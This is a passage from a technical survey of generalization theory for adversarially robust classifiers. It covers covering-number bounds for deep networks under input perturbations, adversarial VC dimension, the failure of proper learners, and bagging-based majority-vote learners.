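All four papers replace the infinite class of networks with a finite one. A ζ-cover of a class $G$ is a finite set of functions such that every function in $G$ lies within ζ of one of them, where the distance is the root-mean-square difference on the sample:

$$\|g-g'\|_S=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(g(z_i)-g'(z_i)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The covering number $N(\zeta)$ is the size of the smallest ζ-cover.

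The linear scores $wx$ with $|w|\le1$ give an example on the four training inputs from the first section, −1.6, −0.9, 0.7 and 1.8. The inputs' root-mean-square size is 1.33, so the scores with weights $w$ and $w'$ are $1.33\,|w-w'|$ apart. At accuracy ζ = 0.2, the function with weight $w$ can represent every function whose weight is within 0.15 of $w$. Seven evenly spaced weights cover the interval from −1 to 1, so $N(0.2)=7$. Halving ζ doubles this to $N(0.1)=14$.

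A small cover implies a small Rademacher complexity. Massart's lemma limits the complexity of $N$ functions with root-mean-square size at most $c$ to $c\sqrt{2\ln N/n}$. Replacing each function in the class by its nearest neighbour in the cover changes the correlation with the random signs by at most ζ. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(G)\le\zeta+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\zeta)}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 inputs of the same typical size and ζ = 0.01, the cover has 134 functions and the bound is 0.052. The actual complexity is about 0.011. Dudley's integral, a refinement that most of the papers use, combines covers of every accuracy:

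$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(G)\le\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^c\sqrt{\ln N(\zeta)}\,d\zeta.$$

This often removes a factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$, in return for a larger constant.

The bound depends only on the logarithm of the covering number, but this can still be large. A grid with $k$ values for each of $D$ weights contains $k^D$ networks, and the logarithm of that number is $D\ln k$. A bound based on such a grid grows like $\sqrt{D/n}$, so it is of little use when a network has more weights than training examples.

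### Comparing two networks at one attacked input

A grid of weights covers the worst-case margins only if networks with similar weights also have similar worst-case margins. They do, even though the attacker may choose a different input against each network, and the proof is short.

Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the margins of two networks on the same example, as functions of the input. Let $x_1$ minimise $g_1$ over $B(x)$, and let $x_2$ minimise $g_2$. Suppose that $g_1(x_1)\ge g_2(x_2)$. Since $x_1$ minimises $g_1$, we have $g_1(x_1)\le g_1(x_2)$, and therefore

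$$0\;\le\;g_1(x_1)-g_2(x_2)\;\le\;g_1(x_2)-g_2(x_2).$$

If $g_2(x_2)$ is the larger minimum, the same argument applies with the networks exchanged. So the worst-case margins differ by no more than the ordinary margins do at the worst input for the network with the lower worst-case margin. Xiao and colleagues call this input the intermediate adversarial example. The proof for robust losses is the same, with maxima instead of minima.

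In the example with one hidden unit, the worst-case margins for $v=1$ and $v=-0.5$ are 0.5 and −0.75, which differ by 1.25. At the intermediate adversarial example, 1.5, the ordinary margins are 1.5 and −0.75, which differ by 2.25. The choice of input matters because at the other attacked input, 0.5, the ordinary margins differ by only 0.75, less than the worst-case margins do.

The argument assumes only that the minimum exists, which is true when the network is continuous and $B(x)$ is closed and bounded. It needs no formula for the attack. In the covering example, an attacker with ε = 0.5 can raise the root-mean-square size of the inputs from 1.33 to at most 1.81, so ten functions are enough to cover the worst-case margins at accuracy 0.2.

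### Covering the weights

Awasthi and colleagues used this comparison in 2020, inside a proof for networks with one hidden layer, before Xiao and colleagues gave it a name. The network has $m$ hidden units and the score $\sum_ju_j\,\rho(\langle w_j,x\rangle)$. Its activation $\rho$ has slope at most 1 and satisfies $\rho(0)=0$. The weights satisfy $\|u\|_1\le\Lambda$ and $\|w_j\|_p\le W$, the attack is an ℓr ball, and $R_r$ is the largest ℓr norm of a training input. The proof covers all the weights with a grid whose spacing shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, compares each network with its neighbour on the grid, and applies Massart's lemma. The result is

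$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\tilde F)\le\frac{W\Lambda\,\max(1,d^{\,1-1/r-1/p})\,(R_r+\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{m(d+1)\ln(36n)}\Big).$$

The total number of weights is $m(d+1)$. Awasthi and colleagues write $d(m+1)$ because they count $d$ output weights instead of $m$, and the version of the bound in their main text also omits $n$ from the logarithm. Neither error changes the bound qualitatively.

The fraction in front of the bracket, without its $\sqrt n$, is already an upper bound on every worst-case margin, and therefore on the complexity. The theorem improves on this bound only when $n$ exceeds the number of weights times the logarithm. For the MNIST network with 500 hidden units from the semidefinite experiments, this requires more than seven million images.

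Awasthi and colleagues also looked for a bound that does not count weights. For a single ReLU unit they obtain the linear bound, except that positive examples within ε of the origin drop out of its first term because the attacker can always switch the unit off. For a hidden layer of ReLU units, they record which units are on, off or exactly at zero at each example's worst attacked input. For an ℓ2 attack, an explicit formula gives the attack from these states. They group the training examples that have the same states. Let $\Pi$ be the largest number of groups that any network in the class produces, and $C$ the number of different groupings as the weights vary. If $1<r<\infty$ and every training input has ℓr norm at least ε, then $C\sqrt\Pi$ can replace the last bracket of the bound, with the input norm measured in the dual of the weight norm.

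The paper argues that $\Pi$ can be moderate under further assumptions, but it gives no upper bound on $C$. The bound improves on the trivial one only if $C\sqrt\Pi<\sqrt n$. This condition can fail even with two input dimensions and one hidden unit. If the training inputs are spread around a circle, rotating the weight vector switches the unit on and off for one example at a time, so $C$ is at least of order $n$.

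Xiao and colleagues extended the weight cover to any depth, in work that circulated as a preprint in 2022 and appeared in a journal in 2026. They consider $L$ layers whose weight matrices have Frobenius norms at most $M_1,\dots,M_L$, with the same conditions on the activation. To compare a network with its neighbour in the cover, they evaluate both at the intermediate adversarial example and exchange the weight matrices one layer at a time. Changing layer $l$ by $\delta_l$ in norm changes the output by at most

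$$\delta_l\,\prod_{k\ne l}M_k\;\times\;\text{(Euclidean norm of the attacked input)}.$$

The input is the same throughout these exchanges, so no layer needs a fixed sample from the layer below. The logarithm of the covering number is then the sum over layers of the logarithms for the weight matrices alone. With $D$ for the total number of weights, Dudley's integral gives

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\tilde F)\le\frac{24}{\sqrt n}\,\max(1,d^{\,1/2-1/r})\,(R_r+\varepsilon)\,\sqrt{D\ln(3L)}\,\prod_{l=1}^LM_l.$$

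If all layers have width $m$ and the input dimension is at most $m$, then $D$ is at most $Lm^2$, and the bound grows like $m\sqrt{L\ln L}$ for fixed norms. With several classes and a ramp loss of width $\gamma$, the constant becomes $48/\gamma$. The number of classes $K$ affects the bound only through the size and norm of the last layer, whereas the multiclass linear bound of Yin and colleagues has a factor of $K^{3/2}$.

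The Frobenius norms make this bound larger than necessary. The proof uses only two properties of the norm: a matrix of norm $M$ stretches a vector by at most $M$, and $(3M/\delta)^D$ matrices cover a ball of radius $M$ in a space of $D$ weights. Both also hold for the spectral norm, which can be smaller by a factor of up to $\sqrt m$ in every layer. Xiao and Sun quote the bound with the product of the spectral norms.

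### Covering the perturbation set

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, also describe their result as the first for the true robust loss of deep networks. They reduce the attacker's choices to a finite set, then apply existing theory to the networks.

If the loss changes at most λ times as fast as the perturbation, a finite set of perturbations, spaced closely enough, contains one that is nearly as damaging as the worst. The proof replaces each training example with one perturbed copy for each perturbation in this set. The inputs in the enlarged sample are fixed and the loss no longer contains a maximum, so any standard covering bound applies if it controls the largest error over the sample, not just the average.

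With one input dimension, ε = 0.5, λ = 1 and accuracy 0.2, the perturbations −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 are enough, so four training examples become 20. With the 3072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the same spacing gives $5^{3072}$ perturbations per image. Standard covering bounds depend on the logarithm of the sample size, so they grow much less than the number of perturbations. For 50,000 images, the logarithm rises from about 11 to about 4,955, and its square root, which enters the complexity, rises by a factor of about 21.

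For an ℓ∞ attack on a network with spectral norms at most $s_l$, the complexity term of the resulting bound is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{L\,(R_2+\sqrt d\,\varepsilon)}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\prod_{l}s_l\,\Big(\sum_{l}\frac{b_l^2}{s_l^2}\Big)^{1/2}\ln n\;\sqrt{\ln(An)+d\,\ln\frac{6\varepsilon\lambda n}{\gamma}}.$$

Here $A$ collects widths and norms. The formula follows Xiao and Sun's restatement, in which $b_l$ bounds the sum of the Euclidean norms of the incoming weights of each unit in layer $l$. The bound no longer has a separate power of the width $m$, but $\sqrt d$ appears twice. The factor $R_2+\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ is the largest Euclidean norm that an attacked input can have, and its $\sqrt d$ disappears for an ℓ2 attack. The $\sqrt d$ in the last factor comes from counting perturbations and remains even for an ℓ2 attack. Depth contributes about $L^{3/2}$ directly. Xiao and Sun point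 out that λ contains a product over layers, so its logarithm can add another factor of $\sqrt L$.

The advantage of this method is that the perturbation set need not be a ball, as long as the loss changes gradually with whatever the attacker controls. Mustafa and colleagues apply it to attacks that rotate or shear an image. Four numbers describe such a transformation, so 4 replaces $d$ in the last factor, even though the pixel values may change greatly.

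They also prove a faster rate for smooth losses. The ramp loss has a corner at γ, where its slope jumps from $-1/\gamma$ to 0. A smooth version replaces the straight line by the cubic $2(t/\gamma)^3-3(t/\gamma)^2+1$, which flattens out at both ends. Its slope is at most proportional to the square root of its value, so networks with small robust training loss have losses that barely respond to small changes in their margins. The proof needs to cover only these networks, which makes the relevant class smaller. If $A_n/\sqrt n$ denotes the usual complexity term, the bound has the form

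$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)+C\Big(\sqrt{\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)}\,\frac{A_n}{\sqrt n}+\frac{A_n^2}{n}\Big),$$

apart from logarithms and the confidence term. When the robust training loss is zero, only $A_n^2/n$ is left. But zero loss means that every training example keeps a margin of at least γ under the worst attack, which is much more than correct classification. And squaring the complexity term helps only if it is already below 1. A term of 0.1 becomes 0.01, before constants, while a term of 10 becomes 100. The faster rate therefore cannot rescue a vacuous bound.

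### A cover that does not count the weights

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a bound for the setting without an attacker in which width and dimension appear only in logarithms, apart from their effect on the norms. Their main tool is Maurey's sparsification lemma, which they use to approximate a large matrix by the average of a few very simple ones.

Let $a$ be the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a weight matrix $W$. Draw an entry at random, with probability proportional to its absolute value, and form the matrix that has $a$ times the entry's sign in that position and 0 elsewhere. The expected value of this matrix is $W$. The mean $W'$ of $k$ independent draws has an expected squared error of at most $a^2/k$, so some sequence of draws achieves $\|W-W'\|_F\le a/\sqrt k$. Counting both signs, there are $2dm$ possible matrices for each draw, so there are at most $(2dm)^k$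 possible averages. These averages form a cover whose log size is at most $k\ln(2dm)$, where $k$ depends on $a$ and the accuracy but not on the number of weights.

Bartlett and colleagues apply the lemma to the product $WX$, where the columns of $X$ are the fixed inputs to the layer. Xiao and Sun adapted this to attacked inputs, which are not fixed. They define a uniform cover as a set of matrices $W'$ such that, for every permitted $X$, the products $W'X$ cover the products $WX$. The logarithm of its size is about

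$$\frac{a^2b^2}{\zeta^2}\ln(2dm)$$

when $\|X\|_F\le b$, the same as for a fixed $X$.

This definition allows the choice of $W'$ to depend on $X$, which leaves a gap in the proof. The relevant $X$ comes from the intermediate adversarial example, and that example depends on both networks, so $W'$ must be chosen before $X$ is known. Applying the lemma to $W$ itself, as above, closes the gap. A single $W'$ then satisfies

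$$\|WX-W'X\|_F\;\le\;\|W-W'\|_F\,\|X\|_F\;\le\;\frac{ab}{\sqrt k}$$

for every permitted $X$ at once, and the cover is no larger. (Moving its elements into the class, so that they obey the same norm limits, costs at most a factor of 2 in accuracy.) In this form the proof is another cover of the weights. Xiao and Sun write that Maurey's lemma cannot bound such a cover, but it can once the class limits the sum of the absolute weights.

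The theorem assumes spectral norms at most $s_l$, sums of absolute weights at most $a_l$, and activations with slope at most 1 that are zero at zero. It allows any bounded perturbation set. Let $\tilde B$ be the largest Euclidean norm of an attacked training input. For the robust ramp loss of width γ, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants and logarithms,

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)-\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\tilde B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\,\prod_{l=1}^Ls_l\,\Big(\sum_{l=1}^L\Big(\frac{a_l}{s_l}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

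The exponents ⅔ and 3/2 come from dividing the permitted error among the layers to minimize the total cover. Replacing $\tilde B$ with the largest norm of an unaltered input gives the bound in the first version of the paper by Bartlett and colleagues. Their later version replaces $a_l$ with the smaller $b_l$, but its cover depends on the data in a way that does not carry over to attacked inputs.

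The two norms differ substantially for dense layers, although Xiao and Sun call the difference minor. Suppose a layer has 500 inputs, 500 units and independent Gaussian weights of variance 1/500. Its spectral norm is about 2, $b_l$ is about 500 and $a_l$ is about 8,900, so $a_l/s_l$ is nearly 18 times $b_l/s_l$.

The comparison with the weight-counting bound also depends on the weights. For $L$ similar layers of width $m$, and leaving constants and logarithms of $n$ and $m$ aside, the new bound is smaller only when

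$$\frac{a_l}{s_l}<\frac{m\sqrt{\ln(3L)}}{L}.$$

With five layers of 500 units, the threshold is about 165. The Gaussian layer has a ratio of about 4,500, and even an identity matrix, with a single nonzero weight per unit, has a ratio of 500. The new bound scales better if a network grows wider while its total absolute weight stays fixed, but at ordinary widths a bound based on the number of weights can be smaller.

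The table shows how the four bounds grow when the norms in them are fixed, ignoring the size of the attacked inputs and logarithms of $n$, $d$ and $m$.

| | Hidden layers | What the proof makes finite | Growth with width, depth and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues | one | the weights | $\sqrt{md}$ |
| Xiao and colleagues | any number | the weights | $m\sqrt{L\ln L}$, for $m\ge d$ |
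| Mustafa and colleagues | any number | the perturbations | $L^{3/2}\sqrt d$, or $L^2\sqrt d$ if λ grows exponentially with depth |
| Xiao and Sun | any number | the weights, by random sampling | $L^{3/2}$ |

### The √d lower bound

Yin and colleagues had shown in 2018 that some dependence on dimension is unavoidable for ReLU networks under an ℓ∞ attack. If the class contains all networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most $s$, then for some constant $c>0$

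$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(\tilde F)\;\ge\;c\,s\Big(\frac{\|X\|_F}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac dn}\Big),$$

where $X$ now contains the original training inputs.

The proof shows that the class contains linear classifiers. Since $\rho(z)-\rho(-z)=z$, two hidden units with weights $w$ and $-w$ preserve $\langle w,x\rangle$. Intermediate layers copy the two values, and the output layer subtracts one from the other. The first and last layers have spectral norms $\sqrt2\,\|w\|_2$ and $\sqrt2$, so every linear classifier with $\|w\|_2\le s/2$ belongs to the class. A class is at least as complex as any subset of it, so the lower bound for these linear classifiers also applies to the whole class. Xiao and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for classes with limited Frobenius norms, using a network with identity activation.

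As in the linear case, Yin and colleagues contrast this $\sqrt d$ with a standard upper bound that has no such factor. The contrast seems to conflict with Xiao and Sun's result that the standard bound survives an attack almost unchanged. The two results are in fact consistent. An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every coordinate by ε moves the input by a Euclidean distance of

$$\|(\varepsilon,\dots,\varepsilon)\|_2=\varepsilon\sqrt d.$$

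If all training inputs have Euclidean norm $B$, then $\|X\|_F/n=B/\sqrt n$, and the lower bound is proportional to $(B+\varepsilon\sqrt d)/\sqrt n$. In the upper bound, $\tilde B$ is at most $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Adding an attacker therefore replaces $B$ with $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$ in both bounds. For an ℓ2 attack, the upper bound has $B+\varepsilon$ instead, with no explicit power of $d$.

The bounds agree only in this factor, because the upper bound also contains a sum over layers that the lower bound lacks. That sum can contribute another factor of $\sqrt d$, since the first layer of the linear network above has $a_1/s_1=\sqrt{2d}$ when the entries of $w$ have equal magnitude. If $a_1/s_1$ instead stays fixed as $d$ grows, the class excludes these dense classifiers, and the lower bound no longer applies to it.

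### What a matching bound implies

Xiao and Sun conclude that the complexity of standard and robust generalization is "nearly identical", but they prove this only for upper bounds on the two complexities. The true complexities lie between the upper and lower bounds, which are far apart for most deep networks. Still, the only change common to all the arguments is a larger input norm, and the increase is small for images. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the attack raises the bound by 6%, the same as for a linear classifier.

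The measured gaps differ much more. For the VGG-19 networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the ordinary gap after standard training was 10.45 percentage points. After adversarial training, the robust gap was 58.90 points, with almost no robust error on the training images. Some of this difference could come from the two networks' different weights. But the adversarially trained network also had an ordinary gap of 26.34 points, less than half its robust gap. Its weights are the same in both measurements, so only the input norm and the margin γ can differ in Xiao and Sun's bound.

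The attack shrinks the margin, as in the linear example, and this could in theory account for the difference. The robust gap would then depend on how training places the decision boundary relative to the data, not on how rich the class of networks becomes under attack.

Xiao and colleagues instead compare their bound with a standard bound by Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, and attribute the increase from 26.34 to 58.90 points to the factors that do not depend on training. Those factors are larger in the adversarial bound mainly because it contains the width $m$, which the standard bound does not. But the width appears because the proof uses the number of weights, and the same proof method without an attacker would put it in the standard bound too. Bounding both complexities with the same method cancels the width and leaves only the 6%.

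## What VC dimension does and does not guarantee

The bounds for deep networks limited how fast scores can change with the weights or the inputs. Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) theory uses only the labels that the classifiers in a class can produce. Without an attacker, the VC dimension determines how many examples learning requires in the worst case. With an attacker, a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that the classifier with the best robust performance on the training set does well on new data. It does guarantee this for a majority vote over many such classifiers, and two papers from 2026 show that the vote needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning.

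### VC dimension and dual VC dimension

A class of classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning + and − to the points, some classifier in the class predicts those labels. The VC dimension $V$ is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Threshold classifiers on a line, which predict + above some value, have $V=1$. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the smaller of two points + and the larger −. Intervals, which predict + inside and − outside, have $V=2$, because no interval contains two points and leaves out a third between them. Linear classifiers with an intercept on $\mathbb{R}^d$ have $V=d+1$.

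Sauer's lemma turns $V$ into a count. On $n\ge V$ points, a class of VC dimension $V$ produces at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{V}\binom nj\;\le\;\Big(\frac{en}{V}\Big)^{V}$$

different labellings, far fewer than $2^n$ when $n$ is much larger than $V$. Without an attacker, each labelling gives one pattern of zero-one losses, so the same limit applies to the losses. By Massart's lemma, the complexity term in the generalization bound is then at most $\sqrt{2V\ln(en/V)/n}$. (Subtracting ½ from every loss leaves the complexity unchanged and halves the size of the losses, which removes a factor of 2.) The term goes to zero as $n$ grows, whatever the distribution. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks a classifier with the fewest training errors, therefore learns any class with finite $V$.

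The dual VC dimension $V^*$ swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers whose predictions form every possible pattern as the input varies. Two partially overlapping intervals produce all four patterns, since a point can lie in both, in either one alone, or in neither. Three intervals have six endpoints, which divide the line into at most seven pieces. The two outermost pieces lie outside every interval and so give the same pattern, which leaves at most six of the eight possible patterns. Intervals therefore have $V^*=2$.

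The dual VC dimension $V^*$ of a class with VC dimension $V$ is at most $2^{V+1}-1$. Some classes reach this limit, while for linear classifiers $V^*$ is about the same as $V$. The dual dimension matters for majority votes because it determines how many randomly chosen classifiers are enough to approximate the vote of a much larger set on every input at once.

### Where robust ERM works

A robust empirical risk minimiser (robust ERM) is a classifier in the class with the smallest empirical robust risk. Adversarial training only approximates one. Choosing a robust ERM is proper learning, which means the output must belong to the class. An improper learner may output a classifier outside the class, such as a vote among several classifiers in it.

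The counting argument would cover robust ERM if the class of robust losses had a finite VC dimension, $V_{\mathrm{rob}}$. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, call this number the adversarial VC dimension. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, robust ERM comes within η of the best robust risk in the class, given a number of examples of order

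$$\frac{V_{\mathrm{rob}}\log(V_{\mathrm{rob}}/\eta)+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta^2}.$$

For linear classifiers, Cullina and colleagues show that $V_{\mathrm{rob}}=d+1$ under any ℓr attack of bounded radius, the same as without an attacker. The upper limit follows from the formula for the robust margin. Take more than $d+1$ labelled examples. Their ordinary margins $y_i(\langle w,x_i\rangle+b)$ depend linearly on the $d+1$ numbers in $w$ and $b$, so some nonzero vector $u$ is orthogonal to every list of margins that the class can produce. Choose the sign of $u$ so that its entries add up to at least zero, which means that at least one entry is positive. The attack subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}$ from every margin, so the list $z$ of robust margins satisfies

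$$\langle u,z\rangle=-\varepsilon\|w\|_{r^*}\sum_iu_i\;\le\;0.$$

If a classifier were robust on exactly the examples with $u_i>0$, it would have $z_i>0$ on those examples and $z_i\le0$ on the rest, which would make $\langle u,z\rangle$ positive. No linear classifier produces this pattern of robust losses, so the class can't shatter the examples.

With 50,000 examples in 3072 dimensions, the complexity term is 0.68, with or without an attacker. A larger attack radius doesn't weaken this already weak bound, but it does raise the lowest robust risk a linear classifier can achieve. If the attacker can change some feature without limit, $V_{\mathrm{rob}}$ falls by one, because a robust classifier cannot use that feature.

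Robust ERM also works when the attacker has only $k$ permitted changes for each input. The labels at $nk$ points determine the robust losses on $n$ examples, and Sauer's lemma allows at most $(enk/V)^V$ labellings of those points. The logarithm of this bound is only $V\ln k$ larger than without an attacker. For $V=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $k=100$, the complexity term rises from 0.126 to 0.158. In *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) prove that about $V\log k/\eta$ examples are enough in the realizable case, where some classifier in the class has zero robust risk.

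A ball contains infinitely many possible changes to an input, so $\ln k$ is infinite when $k$ is the number of allowed changes. Mustafa and colleagues could replace the ball with a grid because they limited the slope of the loss. A finite VC dimension sets no such limit, so a classifier's prediction may change anywhere between the grid points.

### Which step of the proof breaks

In an example by Cullina and colleagues, $V_{\mathrm{rob}}$ grows while $V$ stays at 1. The inputs are points with whole-number coordinates, and each classifier predicts + at a single point and − everywhere else. The class has $V=1$ because no classifier gives + to two points. Let the attacker change each coordinate by up to 1, and take the two-dimensional examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both with label −. A classifier fails on both examples if its positive point is (0, 0), only on the first if it is (0, 1), only on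 the second if it is (1, 0), and on neither if it is (1, 1). All four patterns of robust losses occur, so $V_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is at least 2. The same construction in $d$ dimensions shows that $V_{\mathrm{rob}}$ is at least $d$.

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) removes the dependence on dimension. The construction uses $n$ examples with label + whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every subset of the examples, it defines a classifier that predicts + everywhere except at one point in the perturbation set of each example in the subset. No two classifiers share an exceptional point. The resulting $2^n$ classifiers still have $V=1$, because two exceptional points of the same classifier always get equal labels, and exceptional points of two different classifiers never both get −. But each classifier has robust loss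 1 on exactly the examples in its subset, so every pattern of robust losses occurs.

The general theorem about Rademacher complexity still holds for this class, but the argument fails at the step that uses Sauer's lemma to limit the number of loss patterns. Without an attacker, every classifier predicts + on all $n$ examples, so the class produces one loss pattern and its complexity is 0. With an attacker, the robust loss on an example depends on the labels at infinitely many points around it, and $V$ does not limit how many combinations those labels can form. The adversarial Rademacher complexity is ½, the largest possible value.

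### A class that defeats every proper learner

A large complexity makes the bound useless, but robust ERM might still succeed. Montasser and colleagues show that robust ERM can fail, along with every other proper learner.

The smallest case has three inputs on a line, 0, 2 and 4, all with label +, and an attacker with ε = 0.5. The class contains three classifiers, which predict − only at 0.3, 2.3 and 4.3 respectively, so each fails near one input. Suppose the data lie on two of the three inputs with equal probability, and the learner sees one example, at 0. It can rule out the first classifier, but the other two both have zero empirical robust risk. If the second input in the data is 2, the third classifier has zero robust risk and the second has robust risk ½. If it is 4, the reverse holds. A proper learner has to choose a classifier without knowing the second input, so its robust risk averages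 at least ¼ over the two cases. An improper learner can output the majority vote of the three classifiers, which predicts + everywhere because no two of them predict − at the same point.

For a sample of size $m$, Montasser and colleagues use $3m$ inputs and one classifier for every choice of $m$ inputs to fail on. The data distribution is uniform over $2m$ of these inputs, chosen at random, so the classifier that fails on the other $m$ has zero robust risk. After $m$ examples, at least $2m$ inputs remain unseen, and each has probability at least ½ of being in the distribution's support. Whichever classifier the learner picks fails on $m$ inputs, and on average at least $m/2$ of them are among the $2m$ in the support, so its average robust risk is at least ¼. At least one choice of distribution therefore gives an expected robust risk of at least ¼, and for that distribution the robust risk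 exceeds ⅛ with probability at least 1/7.

Combining a copy of this construction for each sample size $m$ gives a single class that no proper learner can robustly learn with any amount of data. The copies use separate groups of inputs, and the classifiers built for one group predict − on the inputs of all other groups, so the VC dimension is still 1.

The perturbation sets in this example are ordinary balls of fixed radius, so the failure comes from the unusual classifiers. The construction requires about ten million private points in each ball when $m=10$, and this number grows exponentially with $m$. It therefore also shows that proper learners sometimes need on the order of $\log k$ examples when the attacker has $k$ options.

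The 2019 paper left open whether a realistic class of neural networks can fail in this way. For networks with bounded weights, the covering bounds of the previous section rule out a failure that persists at every sample size, at least for the robust ramp loss. Bounded weights limit the slope of the network's score, so it can't have a large positive margin at one point and a negative one right next to it. But those bounds require so many examples that they guarantee little at the sample sizes used in practice.

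### The first improper learner

Montasser and colleagues also prove that every class with finite VC dimension $V$ is robustly learnable by a majority vote, for any perturbation sets.

1. Run robust ERM on every subset of the training set that has a certain size, of order $V$.
2. Treat every perturbation of every training example as a point that the vote must classify correctly. The classifiers from the first step are finite in number, so they produce finitely many patterns of predictions, and one point for each pattern is enough.
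3. Choose voters by boosting, which repeatedly puts more weight on the points that earlier voters got wrong and then adds a classifier whose weighted error is below ⅓. One always exists. By ordinary VC theory, some set of order $V$ points has the property that any classifier in the class that labels them correctly has a weighted error below ⅓. Robust ERM on the training examples behind those points produces such a classifier. Boosting ends with at least 5/9 of the votes correct at every point.
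4. Keep a random sample of order $V^*$ voters. By the definition of $V^*$, this changes the vote share by less than 1/18 at every point, so the majority stays correct.

The final vote has zero empirical robust risk, and about $V\cdot V^*$ of the training examples determine it completely. The other examples therefore act almost like fresh test data. If $k$ examples determine the vote, its robust risk is at most

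$$\frac{k\ln n+\ln(1/\delta)}{n-k}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where the term $k\ln n$ pays for the freedom to choose which $k$ examples to use. This proof never asks whether the robust losses of the whole class converge, so it avoids the step that failed.

The learner needs about $VV^*/\eta$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, and this number can be exponential in $V$. The product $VV^*$ can reach 20,470 for $V=10$ and about 42 million for $V=20$. The learner also calls robust ERM about $n^V$ times, which is impractical for all but the smallest problems.

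### Why voting helps

Seven years later, two papers removed the factor $V^*$ from the sample size. In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, analysed bagging, an old method that trains many classifiers on random resamples of the data and lets them vote. Each voter is a robust ERM on a resample drawn with replacement. In the realizable case, the vote has robust risk at most η with probability at least 1 − δ, given a number of examples of order

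$$\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{\eta}.$$

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) independently proves the same rate. It uses a different resampling method, binomial bagging, which keeps each training example with probability ½.

Both results rely on the fact that the attacker must choose one altered input against the whole vote. Let $h_A$ be the robust ERM trained on a random subsample $A$. For any example $(x,y)$,

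$$\max_{z\in B(x)}\Pr_A\big[h_A(z)\ne y\big]\;\le\;\Pr_A\big[h_A(z)\ne y\text{ for some }z\in B(x)\big].$$

The left side is the largest share of voters that a single altered input can fool. The right side is the chance that the attacker can fool a randomly chosen voter, using a different $z$ for each voter if needed. In the counterexample, the right side can stay large for any amount of data, but the left side is small because each classifier fails at points where the others don't. If the left side is below ½, the majority vote is correct everywhere in $B(x)$.

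### Counting the leave-one-out mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove the realizable case as follows. Take $n$ examples that some classifier in the class labels correctly under every attack. For every subset $A$ of the examples, let $h_A$ be the output of robust ERM on $A$. For each example $i$, take the majority vote of the classifiers $h_A$ over the $2^{n-1}$ subsets $A$ that do not contain $i$. Call $i$ a mistake if this vote is wrong at some point of $B(x_i)$, and let $z_i$ be one such point. They show that the number of mistakes, $q$, is at most $60V$, however large $n$ is.

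**Many subsets produce many errors.** For each mistake $i$, at least half of the subsets without $i$ give a classifier that is wrong at $z_i$. These make up at least a quarter of all $2^n$ subsets. Averaged over all subsets, $h_A$ is therefore wrong at $q/4$ or more of the $q$ fixed points. Since it can't be wrong at more than $q$ of them, at least 1/16 of the subsets must produce $q/5$ or more errors. If a smaller fraction did so, the average would be below

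$$\tfrac1{16}\,q+\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot\tfrac q5=\tfrac q4.$$

**Many subsets share one error pattern.** The points $z_i$ are fixed, so Sauer's lemma applies to them directly. For $q\ge V$, the classifiers produce at most $(eq/V)^V$ different patterns of errors on these points. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least

$$\frac{2^n}{16\,(eq/V)^V}$$

different subsets.

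If a subset contains example $i$, robust ERM on that subset is correct on all of $B(x_i)$, including $z_i$. A classifier that errs at $z_i$ can therefore come only from a subset that omits example $i$. The subsets whose classifiers share the pattern all omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, so there are at most $2^{n-q/5}$ such subsets.

Comparing the two counts gives

$$2^{q/5}\le16\Big(\frac{eq}{V}\Big)^V.$$

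The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only like a power of $q$, so $q$ can't be large. At $q=60V$ the left side is $4096^V$ and the right side is about $16\cdot163^V$, which is smaller, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger $q$, which proves the claim.

The attacker enters the proof only through the choice of $z_i$, which is fixed before the counting starts. The uniform-convergence argument failed because each classifier had its own worst point in $B(x_i)$, which left no fixed set of points for applying Sauer's lemma. The vote has one worst point per example, and the proof evaluates all the classifiers at that point.

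To apply the result to new data, suppose we draw $n+1$ examples and train on all but one. Each is equally likely to be the one left out, so the expected robust risk is at most $60V/(n+1)$. For $V=10$ and 60,000 training examples, the bound is about 1%. About 6,000 examples are enough to guarantee an expected robust risk of at most 10%. The formula for the 2019 learner gives about three million when $V^*$ is as large as possible, even with its unstated constant set to 1.

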